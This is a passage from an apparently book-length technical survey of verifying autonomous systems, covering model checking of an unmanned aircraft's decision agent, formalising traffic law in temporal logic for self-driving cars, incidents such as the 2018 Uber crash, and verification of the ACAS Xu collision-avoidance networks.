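Most of the properties held when the group first checked them, but some failed. One of these required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that it would not confuse an old reading with a new one. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in a flight and deleted it at only two. With two readings in its database, it might have approved a route without enough fuel to fly it. Nobody had planted this error, and simulated flights had missed it because the aircraft always had enough fuel. The group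 fixed it by adding one deletion to a plan.

Finding this bug is better evidence for model checking than finding the planted error was. But AJPF found it only because somebody had thought to write a property about deleting fuel readings, which the rules for pilots don't cover.

### What simulation added

The first model had no distances, so Webster and colleagues could not use it to test the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others. They built a second model with the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft. The unmanned aircraft detected the other one, turned right, and turned back once they had passed each other. The researchers varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and AJPF confirmed that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart every time.

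They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet:

| Source | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |
| First version of the model | 1,129 feet |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 feet |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. The group measured the turn rate in the simulator, 0.83° per second, and added it to the model. This reduced the difference from 309 feet to 109, and the 500-foot property still held for every sensor range.

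The remaining difference is in the dangerous direction, because the model puts the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. If the model overstates the separation by 109 feet at every range, a proof of 500 feet in the model guarantees only 391 feet in the simulator. The group could have allowed for this by checking for 609 feet. The simulator may also be wrong about real flight, but without it the group would not have noticed the unrealistic turns.

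This second proof is also much narrower than the first, covering a single manoeuvre with the other aircraft coming from one direction at a constant altitude. Each sensor range has only one run, so the search amounts to about a thousand automated tests with a check at every step. Webster and colleagues note that a model with only a yes-or-no alert covers every possible encounter but cannot represent distance, while a model with distances may leave out encounters that matter.

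Some evidence suggests that simple simulations are useful. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. The researchers could reproduce all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. This shows that a simulation can reproduce known bugs, but discovering bugs also requires the right scenarios, as the fuel bug illustrates.

### Right choices on wrong beliefs

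Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying choices instead of outcomes. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. And people judge each other in a similar way, accepting that someone behaved safely if they made the safest decision they could with the information they had. In symbols, if the agent believes that doing *φ* will lead to something bad, it must not intend to do *φ*:

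$$B\,(\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{bad}) \rightarrow \neg I\,\varphi$$

This separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that is mistaken about the danger, which helps an investigator because the two failures need different fixes. But an agent with no beliefs about the consequences of its actions can never violate the formula, so a safety case also needs evidence that the agent's beliefs are accurate and complete enough.

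Their search-and-rescue robot shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. AJPF proved that the robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot could still miss someone under rubble. If engineers also assume that its sensors are accurate, they can draw a stronger conclusion:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{proved:}\quad & B\,\mathit{can\_leave} \rightarrow (B\,\mathit{found} \vee B\,\mathit{empty})\\
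\text{assumed:}\quad & B\,\mathit{found} \rightarrow \mathit{found}, \qquad B\,\mathit{empty} \rightarrow \mathit{empty}\\
\text{therefore:}\quad & B\,\mathit{can\_leave} \rightarrow (\mathit{found} \vee \mathit{empty})
\end{aligned}
$$

Avoiding a collision in the 2014 study depends on a longer chain:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If an intruder is near, the agent believes it | Assumption about the sensor |
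| If the agent believes it, the agent switches to avoidance mode | Proof with AJPF |
| In avoidance mode, the planner finds a safe route to the right | Assumption about the planner |
| The aircraft follows the route | Assumption about the flight controls |

Simulated flights test all four steps together, but only for the encounters someone chooses to simulate. Engineers can test the sensor and the flight controls with ordinary methods. If the sensor relies on a neural network to recognise aircraft, the first step may be the hardest to support with evidence.

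The proved step also has no deadline. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 160 knots each and the sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet, they will meet about 37 seconds later. An agent that switched to avoidance mode after 40 seconds would still satisfy the formula.

The group needed a second tool to verify vehicle platoons, convoys in which a control system keeps the distances between vehicles and an agent in each vehicle decides when to join or leave. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) explains that AJPF could not handle timed behaviour and needed too much computing power to verify a whole platoon. The researchers used AJPF to verify the individual agents, with a simplified model of the other vehicles, and used Uppaal, an existing model checker for timed systems, to verify a more abstract model of the platoon. Using both tools can cover more than using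 one, but someone then has to show that the abstract model matches the agents' real programs.

Sensors are sometimes wrong, so engineers would also like to prove that the agent's decisions are probably safe. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to their aircraft model. Fisher later became wary of relying on such models, writing in his 2021 slides that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much.

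### Truly unexpected behaviour

Gerwin Klein led the project that produced the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose operating-system kernel works as specified. He told Muehlhauser that if a system can have "truly unexpected behaviour", then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. His statement and the Liverpool group's claim are mostly about different systems, although they seem to contradict each other. Klein has in mind systems that reason their way to new behaviour, whereas the aircraft's agent selects from 44 plans that people wrote. The agent's choices may surprise an observer, but AJPF can find all of them in the program.

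Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that they did not consider planning and learning in detail. They would like to study how an agent could check a new plan before carrying it out. Klein says that systems which reason for themselves could still be made safe if engineers can show that the reasoning is sound and explore what it implies in the situations they expect. He adds that automated reasoning requires a lot of computing power even for simple problems.

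Klein's claim is too strong if read literally, as an example from the same interview shows. Suppose that no program on a device may overwrite a log file. Engineers could examine every program that can write files, or they could put a small filter in front of the file system that rejects any request to write to the log. Once they have proved that the filter works and that nothing can bypass it, the log is safe whatever the other programs do, even if nobody expected it. But this works only for requirements that a filter can enforce by blocking an action, so a filter cannot protect an aircraft that must act to avoid a collision.

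### How large the agent can be

Model checking becomes much slower as the agent grows. SPIN checked a rule on the simple aircraft model in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes or hours on the rational agent. After the group fixed the fuel bug, AJPF needed almost two hours to search just 365 states and confirm the fuel property, or about 20 seconds per state. Each state represents a long stretch of computation because AJPF runs the real program. The whole search executed about 1.7 billion instructions.

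In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher agreed that proof methods do not scale well and that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. His solution is to keep the agent small by putting planners in separate modules, so that the agent only chooses between the plans they produce. He hoped that a system that might need 100,000 nodes in another kind of model would need only 1,000 rules, or even 100.

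The group also designed the aircraft's agent to have fewer states. It requests information from each subsystem in turn, so they cannot all send it messages at once. A smaller agent is easier to verify, but the proof no longer covers work moved out of the agent, so the result depends more on assumptions about the rest of the system. In 2011 the agent itself had to turn right. By 2014 the turn was the planner's job, and the proof assumed that the planner would do it.

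### Rules that rely on judgement

Webster and colleagues found that the Rules of the Air are imprecise and ambiguous. Many contain an unstated exception, because pilots may break a rule when following it would be dangerous. One rule requires an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing, and the group found no obvious way to write this with "always" and "eventually".

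They did try to formalise one exception. If the approaching aircraft starts turning to its own left, turning right would put both aircraft on the same side, so a sensible pilot would turn left too. They gave the agent beliefs about the other aircraft's intention and replaced the head-on rule with three formulas. The agent turns left if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn left, and turns right if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn right or if it does not know the other aircraft's intention. They proved all three formulas using AJPF.

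The new formulas make the agent more flexible, but they remove some of the protection that the original rule gives. Turning right works without communication because each pilot can expect the other to do it. If the other aircraft dips its left wing for a moment and then turns right, as the rule requires, an agent that has already started turning left will be moving into its path. Whether the exception makes flying safer depends on how well the sensors can detect the other pilot's intentions, which the proof does not address.

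Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that regulators know even less about human pilots. Safety analyses usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers have the advantage of being able to examine an agent's intentions in detail. But unlike a proof about 23 properties, a pilot's training and experience give some reason to expect good decisions in situations that no rule covers.

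It is also unclear how a regulator would use such a proof. Costello and Xu (2020) wrote in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that there was no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions that only qualified pilots may make. Webster and colleagues note that AJPF itself would have to pass a rigorous assessment before aviation authorities could accept its results.

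### Systems without a separate decision-maker

The approach requires a decision-maker that can be separated from the rest of the system. When Muehlhauser asked how common such designs were, Fisher said he had only anecdotal information, since companies rarely reveal how their systems work. Engineers in aerospace and the car industry had given him the impression that the design was spreading, though often under other names. He was not sure whether the same was true of robots.

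Luckcuck and Farrell consider explicit rules easier to verify than neural networks, but Luckcuck points out that someone has to write the rules. Methods that learn from data suit problems where nobody can describe how to reach the right decision. He recommends using rules for high-level choices in safety-critical systems and limiting learned components to tasks such as recognising objects.

This advice is about how to build a system, and it may come too late for one that already exists. Klein told Muehlhauser that verifying code not designed for verification costs significantly more. Fisher and Dennis likewise say that their techniques apply "as long as" the system has a suitable architecture. A single neural network trained to turn camera images into steering commands has no plans or beliefs for AJPF to check, so its developer would have to redesign the system before using this method.

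## Self-driving cars and traffic law: stating what a careful driver does

Even when a car has no separate decision-maker to check, engineers can record its path and compare it with the traffic rules, but they need rules about positions, speeds and times, which traffic law seldom provides. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on using language models to choose a car's manoeuvres, quotes the German rule on following distance, under which drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely "even if that vehicle brakes suddenly". The rule gives no distance. Rizaldi and Immler point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2020) that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, does not define one either.

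Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that courts must be able to judge a case with little evidence, and nobody can tell a judge afterwards that the gap was 38 m. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) add in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that drafters choose phrases like "reasonable distance" so that one rule fits many situations.

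Other rules concern what drivers think. The UK's Highway Code has several hundred rules and guidelines, and *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) notes that many of their clauses advise on the driver's internal decisions. For example, drivers should not assume that they can simply follow an overtaking vehicle. A recording can't show an assumption, so an engineer has to check something visible instead, such as whether there was room for two vehicles to pass.

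Drivers also break the written rules in ways that other drivers accept. Iain Whiteside, director of assurance at the self-driving company FiveAI, gives an example in his interview on the podcast *Building Better Systems*. On narrow British roads with parked cars, drivers flash their headlights to invite an oncoming car through, although this is against the Highway Code. A self-driving car that followed the code by ignoring the signal would hold up traffic.

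### Three sentences about overtaking

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, took three sentences from the German rule on overtaking. A driver moving to the left lane must not endanger anyone behind, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the road user being overtaken. The researchers split the work into two steps. First they wrote the sentences in temporal logic, leaving the difficult words undefined:

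$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Box\,(\mathit{begin\_overtaking} \rightarrow \mathit{safe\_behind})\\
&\Box\,(\mathit{merging} \leftrightarrow \mathit{safe\_to\_return})\\
&\Box\,(\mathit{finish\_overtaking} \rightarrow \mathit{safe\_behind})
\end{aligned}
$$

The double arrow means that the car starts to return exactly when there is room for it.

Defining the words was the second step and took most of the paper. Even "overtaking" had to be split into four moments, which the researchers defined by when the car's outline touches the lane divider and when it is completely inside a lane. For "endangered" they turned to court decisions, which allow an overtaking driver to make the car behind slow down as long as that car can do so safely. They took "endangered" to mean failing to keep a safe distance from vehicles in the fast lane, and "obstructed" to mean failing to keep a safe distance from the overtaken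 vehicle.

This leaves out part of the law. According to the researchers' own legal analysis, a driver returning to the right lane must not force anyone there to brake. Suppose a car doing 15 m/s pulls in 40 m ahead of one doing 20 m/s. With the paper's reaction time and braking power, the safe distance is about 31 m, so the maneuver satisfies the formula. But the driver behind must still slow down within eight seconds to avoid a collision.

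The researchers used Isabelle, a theorem prover, to prove that their safe-distance checker is correct in every case covered by their equations. They then generated a program from the formal definitions and ran it on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre by an existing self-driving car controller. The manoeuvre satisfied the first and third formulas but failed the second, because at some point the car had room to return but was not starting to do so.

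Going by the published figures, the car seems to have been right to wait. It was travelling at 16.7 m/s when it began overtaking a car doing 11.1 m/s. Because the other car was so much slower, the safe distance between them was only about 1.4 m. If the overtaking car held its speed, the formula required it to cut back in with that gap, roughly three seconds before it actually began to return. The theorem prover would not flag this, since a collision is impossible under the stated assumptions.

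To make the manoeuvre pass, Rizaldi and colleagues replaced the double arrow with a single one, so that a car may return only when there is room. A car that never returns to the right lane also satisfies this version, so the rule no longer requires a return "as soon as possible". Webster and colleagues met a similar phrase in the Rules of the Air and could not formalise it either. Rizaldi and colleagues mention logics with time limits as a way to relax the rule. An engineer could then write "within 5 s of having room", but would have to choose the time limit.

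### Nine motorway rules and their numbers

Maierhofer and colleagues aimed to cover more of driving. They combined German traffic law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers into a set of motorway rules, nine of which their paper gives in full. They restated each rule in precise English before writing it as a formula, so that lawyers could check the English version without reading logic. The rules assume a motorway with no intersections and with oncoming traffic physically separated.

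Many phrases needed a number that the law does not give. The researchers list their choices as "user-defined" parameters, which include these:

| Phrase or idea | Number chosen |
|---|---|
| Only slightly faster than traffic on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Braking abruptly | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Driving so slowly as to impede traffic | 54 km/h or more below the permitted or suggested speed |
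| Time to restore a safe gap after someone cuts in | 3 s |
| Reaction time | 0.3 s |
| Hardest possible braking | 10 m/s² for the car itself, 10.5 m/s² for others |

Choosing different numbers can turn a lawful manoeuvre into an unlawful one. A formula can also leave out relevant circumstances. The rule against unnecessary braking considers only vehicles, so when none is ahead, it counts any braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary, even if the driver is braking for a deer or a fallen ladder.

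The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the same misplaced arrow as the jet engine's requirements. In outline, it is

$$\mathit{unnecessary} \leftrightarrow (\mathit{acceleration} < 0 \rightarrow \mathit{no\_good\_reason})$$

When a car is not braking, the part in brackets is true, so this definition counts a car cruising at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. The intended word was presumably "and". The program used in the tests must have had the correct version, because almost 95% of the cars passed.

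Those cars were ordinary traffic from a public collection of German motorway recordings. The researchers checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| Not passing on the right | 99.2% |
| Stopping, reversing, emergency lane | 100% each |
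| All rules tested | 36.6% |

The three perfect scores are vacuous passes, because no recorded vehicle stopped, turned round or had to make way for an ambulance. The ninth rule, about letting vehicles join the motorway, does not appear because the recordings had no slip roads.

Nearly two thirds of these drivers broke at least one rule in a few seconds of driving, even though the thresholds were not especially strict. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the chosen numbers require a gap of only 11 m, which the rear car covers in less than 0.4 s. If the rear car is travelling at 36 m/s instead, the required gap grows to about 33 m. The assumed reaction time of 0.3 s is also very short for a human driver, and a realistic one would have lowered the score.

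So engineers can't check such a rule set by testing whether good drivers comply with it, unless they already know which drivers are good. They also can't rely on a car to learn the rules by imitation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model trained on expert demonstrations and then scored against encoded Highway Code rules. The model always complied with one rule in clear weather but only about 44% of the time on icy roads, partly because the experts did not always obey it. Further training that rewarded compliance raised the icy-road figure to 100%. For a rule about vulnerable road users, two of the training methods reached 86–90%. These scores measure compliance with the encoded rules, which may differ from the Highway Code in the ways described above.

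### How far behind is safe

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its best-known part is a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
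- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car brakes;
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay;
- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- $b_f$ is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car covers. The gap must be at least the difference between the two.

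Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it travels 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 m to stop. The front car stops in 56 m, so the initial gap must be about 83 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance is only 83 m and the required gap falls to about 42 m.

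A proof that the rear car never hits the front one succeeds whether the engineers assume that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² or at 4 m/s². If they assume 6 m/s² but worn tyres limit the car to 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. A wet road would also limit the front car's braking, but this might not prevent a crash. If the front car could brake at only 5 m/s², a gap of 42 m would still be almost 8 m too short.

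The cautious number has a drawback too. At 30 m/s it requires a gap of 83 m, nearly three seconds of driving, and on a busy motorway other drivers will keep moving into that gap. Whoever sets $b_r$ has to weigh the risk of a crash against the flow of traffic, and can't settle that by logic. Whiteside told Building Better Systems that the safest autonomous car is one that never leaves its parking space, and that the safety industry accepts some risk.

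The formula also assumes that the car measures the gap accurately. Whiteside describes a contract between the car's perception system and its planner, much like the rover's contracts. The contract might guarantee that perception is wrong by no more than 1 m for vehicles within 20 m, and by up to 10 m in rain. The planner then keeps further back or slows down to allow for the error. He sees proving that perception stays within these limits as a major problem, because 1 m may only be the largest error that engineers have seen so far.

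Comparing where the two cars stop is sufficient only if the rear car brakes no harder than the front one. Rizaldi and colleagues had to deal with the other case in their proof. Suppose that the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², so that it stops after 50 m. The rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², so that it stops after 45 m. Even with no gap at all, the rear car would end up 5 m behind, at least on paper. But it starts out faster, and would pass through the front car before falling back. Ignoring reaction time, the gap it needs is

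$$\frac{(30-20)^2}{2\,(10-4)} \approx 8.3\ \mathrm{m}$$

A tester who looked only at stopping positions would have missed this error. Theorem proving is well suited to finding such errors because the prover accepts a proof only when it covers every case.

No car can guarantee a safe gap at every moment, because another driver can cut in. In the terms used for the rover's requirements, the rule is not realizable. Maierhofer and colleagues suspend it for 3 s after a cut-in begins. During those seconds their safe-distance rule requires nothing, so a car could accelerate and still comply if it restored the gap in time. Whiteside's team asks for more. As he describes it, the car must start braking within about half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again, in about three seconds:

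$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{unsafe\_cut\_in} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 0.5\,\mathrm{s}}\,(\mathit{braking}\ U_{\le 3\,\mathrm{s}}\ \mathit{safe\_gap})\bigr)$$

*U* means "until". Whiteside says that the time limits can also vary with speed.

### Larger sets of rules

Other groups have formalised rules for other kinds of road. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways, and *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers German intersections with and without traffic lights. Restricting the rules to one type of road is reasonable if the car drives only on roads of that type. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include the weather and time of day as well as the road.

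Formalising rules by hand is slow, so Zin and colleagues tried using a language model to do it. Their test set consists of twenty rules that German courts had inferred from a single road marking, the solid white line. One is that neither a vehicle nor its cargo may stick out over the centre line. Another allows properly stored cargo to do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A third allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases".

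The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to translate the twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The best method, which had the model first identify who may do what and describe the scene, produced 15 correct translations. Giving the model 19 worked examples instead produced 12, or 11 when the rules were first reworded in a stricter form of English. With so few rules, a difference of three is weak evidence that one method is better. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

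But they could not fix every problem the study found. For rules about distance, GPT-4.1 tended to write conditions such as *safe_distance*, which took two vehicles as arguments and, like the law itself, gave no number. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. The model also did not reliably specify which rule should take priority when two conflict. Several researchers handle such conflicts by ranking the rules, though someone must then justify the ranking. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes methods that relax lower-priority rules when a car can't satisfy them all.

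The largest set comes from *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which divides four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and labels each with the situations it applies to, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". The car's situation then determines which provisions apply, and a small language model turns those provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

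The researchers scored these lists on how closely their words matched those in lists written by people, with 1 being a perfect match. Their method scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice as high as the best alternative they tried. Shared words are a poor test of legal meaning, though, since a list can omit an "unless" and still score well. The output is also ordinary text, so phrases such as "safe distance" would still need to be defined in numbers.

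Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that reports a car's violations as they occur. They used it at a national competition with 20 self-driving systems from research institutions, which drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. Eighty-five per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double yellow lines, although the rule against crossing a double line is among the easiest to write. Experts confirmed the monitor's reports. The organisers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so the results do not show how often these systems would break the law on an ordinary drive.

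### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

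The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board also found that the software's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. It concluded that the crash probably happened because the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, was not paying attention, but it also criticised how Uber managed safety.

This was mainly a failure of requirements, because software that did everything its design called for could still have hit her. Uber's engineers no doubt wanted the car to avoid people everywhere, but when they divided that aim among the parts of the software, no part was required to handle someone crossing in the middle of a block. Leahy and colleagues' example of stopping ten feet from a pedestrian would also have to be divided among the parts without leaving such a gap. A model checker could have exposed the gap, but only if its model included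 people crossing where they should not.

The missing requirement would have been easy to write, and nothing in traffic law made it hard to notice. Engineers working only from traffic law might still have left it out, because a rule about where pedestrians must cross can lead them to assume that pedestrians will cross only there.

### Stopped school buses

In 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into how Waymo's driverless taxis behaved around stopped school buses. Later that year, Waymo issued a recall to update the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass a bus that was letting children on or off. Jian and colleagues cite the investigation and the recall as examples of oversight in response to incidents.

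American drivers learn this rule before they get a licence. While the bus shows its flashing red lights and stop sign, they must not pass it:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{bus\_signalling} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{passing})$$

States differ on details, such as whether the rule applies to drivers on the other side of a divided road, but their published laws specify these details. The cars therefore failed to meet a clear, well-known requirement, and writing it more formally would not have been enough to prevent this. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had told it about a software update, so even engineers who knew what was wrong did not fix it at the first attempt.

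The car has to recognise the bus and its signals from any angle, remember them when a lorry blocks the view, and decide when the bus has finished its stop. It may have failed at one of these tasks, or the company's own requirement may have been wrong. If an engineer had specified that the car should stop and then proceed once its path was clear, the car may have met that faulty requirement perfectly. A recall notice describes what the vehicles did on the road, which is not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

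### What the law asks for

Legislators have mostly compared automated cars with a good driver instead of writing a complete list of rules for them. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself safely and legally if it drives to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act therefore does not require a vehicle to obey every rule at every moment, as a formula beginning with □ does. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

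The standard of "careful and competent" driving is easier to apply to a person than to a program. A court can look at a single case after the event and ask what a sensible driver would have done in the circumstances. A developer has to answer that question in advance, for all the circumstances the car will meet. The motorway recordings suggest that the developer also can't define the standard as what most drivers do.

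United Nations rules are more specific for a narrow task. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It requires them not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it defines part of this with a formula. When a slower vehicle cuts in after giving enough visible warning, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

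$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}} + 0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

where *v* is the difference in speed. If the difference is 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 s, which corresponds to a gap of 12 m. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay.

Here regulators have chosen the numbers that Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose themselves. A car with worn tyres may still be unable to brake at 6 m/s², but it is now clear who is responsible for the choice, and every manufacturer can test against the same limit. Regulators could set these numbers because the regulation covers one manoeuvre on one kind of road. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, still in draft at the start of 2026, relies more on each manufacturer's own safety case.

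### Evidence in place of a complete rule set

Many engineers would reply to the difficulties above that nobody needs a complete formal rule set. Society licenses human drivers without one, and the UK Act requires only acceptably low risk. Developers can support a claim of low risk with a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence, like the inspection rover's assurance case. The evidence can include tests, simulation and records from the road.

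In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) uses the title's term for stated requirements that fail "to capture what we actually want", and argues that such failures are perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. He says that the first requirements are always incomplete, and that engineers working from requirements tend to add a new one only after finding each bug. Developers who train a single network to drive may begin with little more than the instruction to imitate good drivers but be safer. Hollander has long experience of the problem, but he also has a commercial interest in this view because he is a founder of Foretellix, which sells tools for testing self-driving cars.

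Whiteside's alternative is to run enormous numbers of simulated scenarios that mix different risks, such as weather, faults in the car, road layouts and aggressive drivers. Engineers look for near misses as well as collisions, and extend the scenarios when they discover something they had not considered. They also test just outside the design domain, for example by having it start to snow on a car meant to drive only in dry weather. Many of the checks are statistical, so a result might be that near-collisions per kilometre have risen 30% since the week before. Whiteside judges results this way because even the best racing driver might be unable to avoid some of the simulated collisions, so a crash does not always mean that the software is at fault.

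This approach can find missing requirements, which a proof cannot do. Randomly placing pedestrians along a simulated road would have had a good chance of revealing the gap in Uber's design. The approach also works better than proof for rules with many exceptions, such as Hollander's example, "don't drive on the sidewalk, except...".

But someone has to decide what the statistics count. In one of Hollander's own examples, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. A collision rate would not have revealed this problem. Somebody had to recognise that standing still could be dangerous before a tester could write a check for it, and that check is a requirement even if testers don't call it one.

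An overall rate can also hide a serious failure in a rare situation. According to Jian and colleagues, Waymo reported more than 14 million trips in 2025. Suppose that a car encounters a stopped school bus on one trip in 1,000 and illegally passes it 1% of the time. Waymo's cars would then commit at least 140 violations a year, or one per 100,000 trips. Most would injure nobody, so the accident rate would hardly change. An engineer who counted only the trips with a stopped school bus would see the 1% immediately, but would first need to have the school bus rule in mind and a precise test for when a car has broken it.

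Evidence from the road also takes a long time to collect, as the calculation of accident-free hours showed. Developers can use proofs and simulations earlier, but these depend on assumptions that only real driving can test. A safety case can combine evidence from both stages. For example, developers can prove that a car keeps its distance if it can brake at 6 m/s², measure how hard the fleet's cars actually brake in the rain, and use a monitor to count how often the gap is too small. This requires an exact rule for following distance, but reviewers can watch recordings to judge whether a car returned to its lane "as soon as possible".

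## Two aircraft neural networks, one with written requirements and one without

Sifakis and Harel suggested proving a system correct on the assumption that its learned part is right, but someone still has to define "right". Engineers have been able to write such definitions for a set of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, because the inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody has an equivalent definition for a network that works out an airplane's position on a taxiway from camera images, so researchers check other properties instead.

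A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The weights are not chosen by hand; a training program adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In both aircraft networks the weights stay fixed after training, unlike those of a network that keeps learning in flight.

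### A table squeezed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer system for the same job, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used an optimisation program to work out the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the answers in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

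Each network has five inputs:

- *ρ*, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- *θ*, the direction in which the intruder lies;
- *ψ*, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- $v_{\mathrm{own}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{int}}$, the two speeds.

The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use. That network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turns to the left or right.

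A network's answer depends only on its current inputs, so its requirements need no "always" or "eventually". Here is the one for an intruder coming head-on, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \ \wedge\ |\theta| \le 0.06 \ \wedge\ \psi \ge 3.10 \ \wedge\ v_{\mathrm{own}} \ge 980 \ \wedge\ v_{\mathrm{int}} \ge 960\\
&\qquad \rightarrow\ \mathit{score}(\mathit{clear}) \text{ is not the lowest}
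\end{aligned}
$$

Under the English version, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The formula covers much less, because at the speeds it specifies, the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet per second and the aircraft pass each other within a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A proof of this formula shows that the network gives sensible advice when it is almost too late for the advice to help, but does not cover a head-on encounter that starts two miles out.

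### One linear case at a time

The ACAS Xu networks use a common type of neuron called a ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Katz and colleagues explain their method with a network that has one input *x*, two ReLUs and one output *y*:

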